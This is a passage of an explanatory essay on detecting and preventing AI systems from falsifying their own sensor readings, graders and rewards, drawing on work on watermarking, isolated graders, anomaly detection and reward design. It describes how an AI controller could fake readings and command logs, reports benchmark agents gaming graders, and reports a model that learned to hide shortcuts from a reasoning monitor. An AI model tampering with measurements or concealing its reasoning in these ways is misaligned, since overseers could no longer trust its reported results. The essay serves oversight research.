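One advantage of OSNMA against an AI that runs the receiver is that the receiver contains no secret to steal. Galileo releases each key only after using it, so the van's AI couldn't sign a false message in time even if it read the receiver's entire memory. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* says that users of SAS won't have to store confidential keys either.

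The receiver must keep its stored keys unaltered. An AI that could write to the receiver's memory could replace Galileo's public key with one of its own and then sign any message it chose. More simply, it could overwrite the coordinates after the signature check.

A signature can remain useful even when the person being monitored has a motive to cheat. For example, a truck driver who has driven too long benefits from a false tachograph record. According to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026), OSNMA, which adds signatures to Galileo's navigation messages, should help authorities enforce driving-time rules by making tachographs harder to spoof. This works only if the driver can't alter the inside of the tachograph.

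A dispatcher could give the van a similar device, a sealed receiver that computes each position and signs it with a key the van's AI can't read. If the AI had the key, a valid signature wouldn't show that the position came from the receiver, because the AI could have signed it. To stop the AI from resending an old position, the dispatcher could include a new random number in each request and require the receiver to sign it together with the position. The AI could still withhold the answer, but the dispatcher would notice.

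*ZK-SenseLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a logged action from a particular set of sensor readings. That would stop an AI from claiming that its readings led to a decision when they didn't. But the proof starts from the recorded readings, so it can't establish that they were true. The van's AI could park next to a device that rebroadcasts satellite signals, and every signature and proof would still be valid.

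### Replayed readings and secret noise

Replay is also a threat in factories and power stations. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. According to Ralph Langner's analysis *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop during the attack, so the monitoring systems showed the plant running normally.

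Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli had analysed this kind of attack a year before the discovery, in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). The abstract of a CITRIS talk, *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares it to intruders playing back old security footage. The attacker doesn't need to understand the plant, only to know that it should be running steadily. Mo and Sinopoli's remedy, *physical watermarking*, adds small random changes to the controller's commands and checks that the readings respond to them.

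A heated tank shows why the noise is necessary. Let *x* be the difference between the tank's temperature and its target, and *u* the heater command that the controller computes from the latest reading. At each step,

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *B*(*u*ₜ + *φ*ₜ) + *w*ₜ

Here *A* is the fraction of the difference that remains after one step, *B* is the strength of the heater, *w* is a small natural disturbance, and *φ* is the watermark, a random number that the controller adds to its command. The controller compares each reading *z* with the one it expected:

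*r*ₜ₊₁ = *z*ₜ₊₁ − *Az*ₜ − *B*(*u*ₜ + *φ*ₜ)

If the readings are true, this residual is just *w*ₜ. Now suppose an attacker replays the readings from *τ* steps ago. The controller computes its commands from those readings, so it also repeats its old commands, and the two sets of commands cancel. The residual becomes

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ₋τ + *B*(*φ*ₜ₋τ − *φ*ₜ)

Without a watermark, only *w*ₜ₋τ is left, which is a genuine disturbance from an earlier time, so the residual looks normal. With a watermark, the readings contain the tank's response to old noise but not to the current noise. The residual is then correlated with *φ*ₜ, which the controller knows, and a statistical test can detect the correlation. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes this version of the test.

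In more complicated systems, the controller has to estimate the state from partial readings, and its estimate may not match the recording when a replay starts. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains that the usual residual test can catch a long replay if this mismatch grows, but is useless without a watermark if the mismatch fades.

The noise makes control worse even when there is no attack. Suppose *B* is 1 and the watermark's variance is a tenth of that of the natural disturbances. The tank's average squared distance from its target temperature then rises by 10%, and the test needs about 125 readings to detect a replay, if we accept 5% false alarms and 5% missed attacks. With a watermark that raises the average squared distance by only 1%, the test needs about 1,100 readings, and with one that raises it by 50%, about 40. *An Online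 Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice of noise as an optimisation problem that trades detection against control performance.

### When the controller is the falsifier

Watermarking relies on the attacker not knowing how the system works. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme catches attackers who listen in on the system without trying to learn how it works, but misses those who work out a model of it. An attacker who has such a model and can see the commands could simulate a healthy tank's response to every random change and report the simulated temperatures.

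An AI that controls the tank already has the model, and it knows *φ* because it adds *φ* to its own commands. The watermark therefore gives no protection against this AI.

The overseer could instead add the noise at the heater, after the AI has sent its command, and keep the values secret. A replay or a simulation would then fail, because the AI couldn't predict the tank's response. But if all the tank's readings pass through the AI, it could alter the true readings instead. If the tank is five degrees too cold, for example, the AI can add five degrees to each reading as it arrives. The altered readings still contain the tank's response to the secret noise, so they pass the watermark's correlation test, which shows that readings are live but not that they are accurate.

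The false readings leave another trace, because a tank that warm would lose heat faster and need more heating than this one is getting. If *A* is 0.9 and *B* is 1, adding five degrees to every reading raises the average residual by 0.5. If the overseer relies on the AI's record of the commands, the AI can hide this too by reporting each command as 0.5 higher than it was. The overseer therefore needs both the secret noise and a separate record of what the heater received.

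It would be better if the AI couldn't alter the readings on their way to the overseer, which would require sending them by a separate route or having the sensor sign them. The secret noise would still be useful, because it could reveal a device that feeds an old recording to the sensor.

### Switching off the sensor's own signal

Radar and lidar are *active* sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. *PyCRA* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2015) uses this for a simple test in which the sensor stops transmitting for brief, random moments. Without interference, the returning signal stops too because there is nothing to reflect, so a spoofer who is still transmitting can be detected.

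A spoofer could watch for the gaps and stop transmitting too, but their equipment takes time to react, and the sensor checks for a signal during that delay. The researchers tested the idea on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed. How well it works depends on who has the faster electronics. Shin, Son and colleagues argued in *Sampling Race* (2016) that an attacker who samples the signal faster than the defender can stop before the defender's next measurement.

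If an AI runs the sensor, it may choose when to pause the pulses. An overseer could have a separate chip control the timing, but the AI could still alter the data later. It would see the gap in the true readings and could leave it there while changing everything else. The test also doesn't detect decoys. A cardboard box in front of a lidar reflects pulses only when the sensor sends them, as a real obstacle would.

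### A grader the agent can't reach

The overseer can also keep the AI away from the measuring equipment. This is easiest with software, where the grader can test a copy of the AI's work on a different machine.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 2,912 trials in total. At the end of each trial, the benchmark froze the agent's submitted files and passed them to a separate, offline grading program with hidden test cases and its own clean copy of the checking code, so an agent could rewrite every test in its workspace without affecting its score.

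The barrier didn't depend on keeping the grader's design secret. While building the benchmark, the team told agents, including some that could read the grader's source code, to get the highest score they could without doing the intended work.

In the main experiment, which had no such instruction, 38 trials (1.3%) contained an attempt to exploit the grader or the task. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. The audit found a wide range of attempts:

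| What the agent did | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Inkling edited the program that collects its changes, to hide edits outside the permitted files | No gain, and it later undid the edits |
| GPT-6.1 Sol tried many possible starting values for a random generator, to reconstruct hidden answers | It didn't find them |
| Gemini 4 Argon wrote shortcuts for functions in the public examples, in seven trials | All seven failed the hidden checks |
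| Three models returned stored copies of public designs instead of converting new drawings, in ten trials | Six trials earned some reward |
| GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7 each kept scratch memory outside the permitted workspace, in one trial | Both trials earned some reward |

Cole and colleagues later set the eight rewards in the last two rows to zero. Copies of the stored designs had earned little because the benchmark's baseline was already the score of such a copy. In these cases the grader measured the submitted work correctly, but the task or its rules had a gap. Isolation protects the measurement but does not fix a badly designed test.

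This is good evidence that isolation works against occasional attempts at tampering, but weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attack. The agents had no network access apart from a search tool, and few of them tried to tamper with anything. OpenAI's July agents worked together for days, and a barrier has to withstand that kind of effort too. Everitt and colleagues found that a grader with its own sensors can give an agent more reason to tamper, which makes a strong barrier more important.

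*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) shows how many precautions a benchmark needs without this separation. Its grader, a language model, examines the agent's code in the same container (an isolated software environment) where the agent worked. The benchmark therefore stops any programs the agent left running, and the grader ignores instructions the agent left in files. The step that records the agent's changes doesn't rely on the agent's settings, which could hide an edit. The benchmark also checks that nobody has replaced the grading program, and takes the grade directly from that program's output, not from a file the agent could have written.

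Each of these precautions blocks a route the designers thought of, but a separate machine also blocks unforeseen ones, as long as the agent can't get into it and the grader treats the submitted files as untrusted. Those files still pose some risk because the grader has to open and run them.

### The staged scene

A grader can check a program by running it again in a clean environment. A dispatcher can't do this with a delivery and has to measure it in the same world the AI acts in, where the AI may be able to change what the sensor detects.

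Suppose a camera at the address reports deliveries, and the van's AI tries to make it show a parcel that isn't there. The dispatcher can send the camera a new random number for each picture and have the camera sign the two together with a key the AI doesn't have. The dispatcher can also switch the porch light on and off at secret, random moments and check that the picture changes.

| What the AI does | Does the signature catch it? | Does the porch light catch it? |
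|---|---|---|
| Sends an old, genuine picture | Yes | Yes, if the light doesn't match |
| Adds a parcel to a live picture | Yes | No, if the edit follows the light |
| Puts a screen with an old recording in front of the camera | No | Usually |
| Leaves an empty box at the door | No | No |

The two defences complement each other, because the signature protects the picture after the camera takes it, while the light tests what is in front of the lens. Neither detects the empty box, because the camera is working correctly, the picture is live, and there really is a box at the door.

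To catch a faked delivery, the dispatcher has to check for something an empty box lacks. They could ask the customer to read out a code from inside the parcel, or have someone inspect a random sample of deliveries. The inspections must be unpredictable, and the AI must not be able to copy the code or influence the customer. Each additional check gives the AI more to fake. If a convincing fake takes as much effort as a real delivery, the AI has little to gain from faking one.

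But secrets of this kind become less effective with use. An AI that makes thousands of deliveries can learn which features people inspect and reproduce only those, much as the July agents tried to learn what their scorer checked. The dispatcher can think of the code inside the parcel because they know what a genuine delivery looks like. An overseer who doesn't fully understand the work, such as a complicated program or a new drug, may not know which check would distinguish a real success from a good imitation.

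## Detecting falsification by what a system predicts

An overseer who can't tell a real success from a good imitation may be able to find out from the AI's own predictions. If the van's AI leaves an empty box at the door, the overseer sees only a box on camera. The AI's world model also contains the parcel, so the AI has probably predicted both that the camera will show a box and that the parcel will still be in the van.

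A world model is better at detecting an outsider's falsification than the AI's own, because the AI can predict the results of its own tampering. A common measure of surprise is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose the van is on the motorway, and its model gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that the next coordinates will match the address. If an outsider's counterfeit signals make them match, the surprise is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. If the AI has just triggered a fault in its own receiver and is 99% sure the coordinates will match, the surprise is about 0.01, even though the coordinates are the same.

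When an outsider falsifies a sensor reading, the mismatch with the AI's prediction can trigger an alarm, much as a broken meter triggers the residual test in a power grid. The alarm can miss a careful carry-off, in which the spoofer shifts the reported position by a small, plausible amount at each step. But when the AI falsifies the reading itself, it expects the false value, so a mismatch occurs only if the tampering fails.

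The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, illustrates this second problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* with a diamond in a vault. A machine learning system is excellent at predicting what the vault's cameras will show. It predicts a picture of the diamond both when the diamond will stay and when somebody will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. A more accurate predictor doesn't help, because it gets the picture right in both cases, so the overseer has to find out what other information the system has.

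### Do models notice altered text?

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. An outsider who changes that text therefore falsifies the model's input. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested whether models notice such changes. While 19 models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "hammock". Each model was tested on 10,100 combinations of question and substitute word.

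Cetoli measured the models' surprise over the eight tokens after each swap and compared it with the average for an undisturbed answer. It rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. In other words, the typical probability a model gave to its next token fell by between 6% and 42%. Three of the 19 models also served as judges and decided, by majority vote, whether each reply remarked that a word was out of place. The two measures did not go together:

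| Model | Rise in surprise | Replies that remarked on the odd word |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% |

Fewer than one reply in a thousand said that a word had been substituted. When models commented on the odd word, they usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. Most replies, from 62% to 97% depending on the model, became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word.

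The rise in surprise doesn't show that the models knew about the interference, because a stray "canoe" makes a sentence harder to continue no matter who put it there. The rise could still alert an overseer who can read the model's probabilities, and who would learn more from them than from the replies. The models were all small enough to run on one graphics card, and some may not have used their reasoning mode, so larger systems may do better.

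Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more capable models with subtler forgeries. They found harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it would choose independent or big-budget video games, and then inserted text in the model's name that argued for the other choice. They measured *detection* by asking the model afterwards whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, and *resistance* by whether it returned to its usual preference.

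Four of the eight models detected forgeries better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of them, depending on the type of forgery, and never labeled its own text as forged. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on forged and genuine text, was 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. These estimates are conservative because the model had to answer without reasoning first. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of forged reasoning.

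Detection and resistance often came apart, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show:

| What the researchers forged | Detected it but followed it | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| The model's reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| A whole earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected detection, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected resistance. An outsider could therefore make a forgery harder to detect by imitating the model's style, and the model might put up little resistance to a false statement if it has no strong view on the subject.

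Detection also depended on incidental features of the test. In longer programming transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 relied on hidden formatting tags left by the testing software, and removing them changed the results substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled nearly all the programming transcripts as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had written. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to label successful work as their own than failed work. If this tendency is general, models would be less likely to flag a forged record of success than a forged record of failure.

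An overseer may not want models to become too good at recognising text they didn't write. Safety researchers often insert text that appears to be a model's own to see whether the model will continue a harmful plan, and some methods of controlling an untrusted model work by editing its output. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that recognises the insertion could behave well only because it knows it is being tested. When they inserted records of seriously harmful actions, Claude Opus 4.5 said 88% of them were not its own. Wang and colleagues had no genuine records of that kind for comparison, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

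### Telling real success from faked success

None of these tests involves an AI that falsified its own inputs. To detect this, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) proposes using what a model has learned from predicting measurements. *Measurement tampering* occurs when an AI makes several measurements show success although the intended outcome hasn't occurred.

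The overseer starts with a *trusted set* of easy cases, which people understand well enough to know that the measurements have not been falsified. The overseer also has a larger *untrusted set*, where some of the successes are fake and nobody knows which. A model learns to predict the measurements in both sets, including the falsified ones. The task is to turn this model into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones.

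In every trusted case, the diamond is in the vault exactly when all the measurements indicate that it is. A detector trained on these cases alone could therefore learn to identify either the diamond's presence or measurements that indicate it. The van's past deliveries had the same ambiguity.

Roger and colleagues built four sets of examples. The table also shows how well the model could predict whether all the measurements would indicate success, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

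| Examples | How success can be fake | Prediction score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program removes the diamond and makes checks of shine, hardness and description report one | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | An AI misses its profit target and deceives the auditor | 0.91 | The best method was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Several edits to a text imitate the traces of another edit | 0.75 | The best method beat the baselines but left a large gap |
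| Computer programs | A wrong program passes all its tests | 0.80 | The baselines did better than the new methods |

The method that worked best on the stories and edited texts used examples of failed tampering. If a robber takes the diamond and fakes its shine but not its hardness, the measurements disagree, which suggests that somebody interfered. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish such cases from trusted ones. They applied it to cases where every measurement showed success, in the hope that successful tampering would leave similar traces inside the model.

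Another method removed the part of the internal activity that most clearly indicated whether all the measurements would be positive. Real and fake successes both have positive measurements, so a probe trained on the remaining activity may have to rely on whether the diamond is there. A third method learned to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake successes look stranger than real ones.

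These results are dated, since the largest model had seven billion parameters. The examples were also artificial, because people or other programs created the falsifications, and no AI had tampered to achieve a goal of its own. In the last set, the tests gave true results but missed the error, so that set is closer to an example of weak testing than of falsified inputs. The method that learns from failed tampering also depends on the tamperer making mistakes. A capable AI might fail so rarely that the overseer has few examples, and those might not resemble its successful attempts.

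Later work has improved the detectors without making them dependable. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on models whose behaviour changed in particular circumstances. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought the technique might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but not yet for high-stakes ones.

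*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports better scores in a narrower setting, where an image classifier has a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes it give the wrong answer. Three versions of the detector scored between 0.968 and 0.997 when the trusted set was clean. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, scores fell to between 0.878 and 0.931. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

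The drop matters for self-tampering because the people who checked the trusted set could have missed some tampering. If an AI had tampered in a few of those cases, the detector would learn to treat that kind of tampering as normal. Researchers planted the trigger used in the test, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would find a method of tampering that an AI had worked out for itself.

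### A different route to the same reading

ARC hoped for a more general method, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, that would not depend on mistakes by the tamperer. A model ordinarily predicts that several cameras will agree because they all show the same diamond, but when somebody tampers, it predicts that they will agree because the tamperer designed the pictures to match. The predictions are identical, but the model may reach them by different reasoning. An overseer who could recognise the usual reasoning could flag any prediction of success that the model had reached another way.

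The idea requires an efficient way to tell any two such mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* tests that assumption with an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by choosing a smaller number *a* and dividing *aⁿ* by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes.

Every prime passes this test, and most other numbers fail it for some choice of *a*. For example, with *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, not 2, so 15 is not prime. But a few numbers that aren't prime, the *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

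Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. A number *n* passes for every *a* if it has no repeated prime factor and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each prime factor *p*. A prime meets both conditions automatically, because its only prime factor is itself. The Carmichael number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets them because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

In ARC's analogy, a prime stands for a real success, a Carmichael number for tampering, and passing the Fermat test for a good reading. Suppose an AI that knows only the Fermat test has to find a prime with some additional property. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. The AI hasn't hidden anything from its overseer, because nothing in the test distinguishes Carmichael numbers from primes.

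Mathematicians have found better tests, so this isn't a complete counterexample. One test looks for numbers whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. If *n* is a prime greater than 2, the only such numbers below *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. But 67² is 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, so 561 can't be prime.

ARC worries that training might produce something like the Fermat test without anyone having an automatic way to find a better test, just as mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they had a reliable replacement. ARC knew of no clearly different mechanisms that are impossible to distinguish efficiently, but it guessed only a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim that different mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

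If the claim is false, better ways of questioning an AI or reading its internal activity won't be enough. There may be no efficient calculation inside or outside the model that separates real success from fake. ARC suggests making sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than doing the task, which would call for the same defences used against outsiders. Alternatively, sensors could be just robust enough that nobody could falsify them by accident. The overseer would then look for signs that the AI was trying to tamper, which may be easier to recognise than the tampering itself. ARC is uneasy about relying on robust sensors alone, because the most capable AIs might still want to tamper and be held back only by superior force.

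In a more recent account, an ARC researcher lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC now concentrates on explaining how neural networks work well enough to estimate their behaviour without running them on many examples, which could reveal a rare failure that never appeared in testing.

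ARC's plan rests on two assumptions, which Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, assesses in *Returning to ARC*. Christiano thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%, so an overseer shouldn't count on having a general method in time.

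### When training penalises the evidence

A model's written reasoning is a simpler source of evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, a study from OpenAI, showed that one language model could catch another cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and results, and it worked even when the monitor was the weaker model.

Penalising the tampering that a monitor finds can backfire, because a model can avoid the penalty either by no longer tampering or by no longer leaving evidence. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6, tampering earns 1, and developers deduct 0.5 whenever the monitor detects signs of tampering. Visible tampering then earns 0.5, less than honest work, but hidden tampering still earns 1. Training may still lead to honest work if the model rarely finds a way to hide the evidence. OpenAI's study found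 that using the monitor in training could improve behaviour when the training pressure was low.

A Google training run shows the less welcome outcome. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

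| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with features typical of shortcuts (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Frequency of words about such shortcuts in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the run by the model's words would have seen a 61% improvement, although the behaviour got worse. If the features in the first row fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, the number it took silently roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Most of the 61% therefore came from the model using fewer such words rather than openly discussing fewer shortcuts.

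In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although both were single runs, and the first was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Some of the shortcuts may also not have been self-tampering. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

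The same danger applies to probes. Roger and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to remove the incentive to tamper, but if the penalty depends on a probe's output, training can change the internal activity that the probe reads. Outside spoofers also adapt to detectors, but they normally have to learn by trial and error what a detector misses. When developers train an AI against a detector, the training process does this trial and error, even if the AI doesn't intend to hide anything.

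Developers can instead train models to provide the evidence. In a project listed by the research programme MATS, Miles Turpin and colleagues taught models, before reinforcement learning began, to state when they were exploiting their reward. This significantly improved detection afterwards. This training doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, and penalising those statements later could undo the benefit.

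The safer course is to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only to decide which cases people should investigate. But developers who find tampering will usually change the training and check again. If they repeat this until the detector finds nothing, they may choose a model that evades the detector, even though they never trained against its output.

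## Changing what the agent is built to pursue

Detectors and barriers make tampering harder, but an agent that would gain from tampering still has a reason to look for a way around them. Researchers have proposed several methods to try to remove that reason by changing the agent's goal, the feedback that trains it, or how it chooses actions. They designed most of these methods to prevent self-tampering, and even one that fully stops the agent from tampering may fail against an outsider.

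### Scoring the world model instead of the reading

Most of Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box because they judge success by their observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent first learn a model of the world from its observations and actions, then compute its utility from the state of the world in that model. If the van's AI trips its own receiver fault, it knows what it did to the receiver, so its model still places the van on the motorway and the false coordinates add nothing to its utility.

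In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent gets a point each time it correctly predicts a variable, which we can picture as an on/off switch. Every fourth step, the switch moves to a random position. The agent has a sensor that normally shows the position, but the agent can make it show anything.

An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it keeps overwriting the sensor, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent's model predicts this loss, so the agent leaves the sensor alone.

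Hibbard argues from examples and does not prove that all such agents behave this way. The agent needs its sensor only because the switch sometimes moves unpredictably. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself. The designers must also describe the goal before they know what the agent's model will look like. If the goal is for John Smith to be healthy, the agent must find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and his health, and it may find the wrong thing or nothing at all.

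If an outsider secretly reverses the sensor after the agent has learned its model, the reversed readings look just as plausible, because the switch is on as often as it is off. The agent is now wrong on three steps out of four and guesses on the other. It calculates that it averages 0.875 points, but it actually averages 0.125, which is less than it would have averaged if it had blinded itself.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) acknowledges that the method needs an accurate model. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

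But this agent has good reason to help the defender. If it could check the switch with a second sensor, it would discover the reversal, correct for it and average 0.875 again. An agent rewarded for predicting the *reading* would average 0.875 with or without the attack, so it would gain nothing by discovering the reversal. Like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, it could score even higher by overwriting the sensor.

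### The reward function has to read the beliefs correctly

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's idea as a *belief-based reward*, where the reward function receives the agent's internal estimate of the world instead of the observation. They conclude that this prevents tampering with the inputs only if the reward function can correctly infer from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has completed the task.

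Suppose the van's AI represents its beliefs as two numbers, 0.9 for "at the address" and 0.1 for "somewhere else". Further training could reverse their order, and an unchanged reward function would then reward the van for being confident that it was somewhere else. The beliefs of a large neural network are much harder to interpret than two numbers, and the probes that Roger and colleagues tested could only partly distinguish real success from fake.

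The agent's beliefs also have to include the facts its goal depends on. If no observation ever reveals whether the parcel arrived, a model that learns by predicting observations won't predict any better by keeping track of the parcel. The grid with fake diamonds meets this requirement because the agent's view is accurate at first and the agent can clear it again later, so its model predicts better if it keeps track of where the real diamonds are.

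Everitt and colleagues also consider a *history-based reward*, which depends on the full record of the agent's actions and observations. If some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, a history-based reward function can reward the agent only while it acts that way. In the diamond grid, it would reward the agent for taking one step up, walking to the right and then stopping. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but the design is impractical because designers who knew the right steps could program them directly.

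Neither belief-based nor history-based rewards protect against an outsider who deceives the agent. If counterfeit signals convince the van that it has arrived, it receives a belief-based reward even though it is mistaken. A history-based reward could go to a van that drives until its coordinates match the address, even if the signals made it stop in the wrong street. Beliefs only summarise what the agent has seen and done, so computing the reward from them adds no new evidence.

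### Treating reward as evidence

Designers often can't specify what they want in terms of the state of the world. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that learns what they want from its rewards, treating each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function that it tries to maximise. This is not enough by itself, because the agent can falsify the evidence.

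In their example, a chess agent is unsure whether its designers want it to win. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that they value a loss at −1 and a 1/3 chance that they value it at 1. A neutral outcome is worth 0 either way. The agent could lose on purpose and make its sensor report a reward of 1. Only designers who like losses would give that reward, so the agent would become certain that losing is good. It therefore values the plan at 1, the highest possible value.

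Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's actions. For each state *s* that an action might lead to, the agent compares two probabilities for every possible reward *r*:

- *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that it will observe *r*.
- *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the designers' utility function assigns *r* to that state.

The agent may take the action only if the two probabilities are always equal. The plan to lose and fake the reward fails this test, because the agent is certain to observe a 1 but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that the correct reward for a loss is 1. Losing without faking the reward has a value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral outcome.

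The general theorem says that the value of any permitted action *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *C*(*u*) *u*(*s*)

where the sum covers all states *s* and all candidate utility functions *u*. The observed reward does not appear in this formula, so the agent cannot increase an action's value by planning to fake the reward. It can still learn from the rewards it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

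They also tested the idea in a model with 20 states. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state with a faked maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with accurate rewards. Both the theorem and the test cover a single action followed by a single reward.

The theorem doesn't protect the agent from tampering by other people. Everitt and Hutter assume that the reward is accurate unless the agent itself chooses to falsify it, but they acknowledge that someone else might falsify it. Suppose the chess agent loses a game and an outsider secretly changes the reward from −1 to 1. The agent becomes certain that its designers like losses, and if it plays again, it will try to lose. An agent that allowed for false rewards would change its beliefs less, but its designers would have to tell it how likely such rewards are.

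If the agent knows in advance that an outsider will make every reward read 1, its two probabilities may disagree for every action, which would leave it with no permitted action.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* describes a more practical way to judge new evidence by the agent's current goal. Before learning from an experience, the agent forecasts how its training would go with and without it. The agent scores both forecasts using what it has already learned about reward, and accepts the experience only if learning from it wouldn't lower the score. This method reduced reward hacking in a range of environments while agents kept improving at the intended task.

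That test does not depend on who caused the experience, so it might also reject an outsider's false reward. But an outsider who falsified the agent's early rewards could corrupt the standard it uses to judge later ones.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Designers can also keep the same goal and change which action each piece of feedback affects. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that picks two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, so an action that tampers with the rating doesn't get credit for the altered rating.

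For example, suppose a supervisor gives honest work a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. The agent currently chooses each action half the time:

| What the supervisor rates | Average rating for work | Average rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent took | 1 | 10 |
| A separately chosen action | 6 | 5 |

When the supervisor rates a separate action, tampering still inflates half the ratings, but it does so equally often for both actions, so work keeps its one-point advantage. Uesato and colleagues prove that training then has the same average effect as it would without tampering, provided that tampering adds the same amount to every action's rating.

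This method, *decoupled approval*, was tested in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so an agent can falsify the feedback by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
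| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

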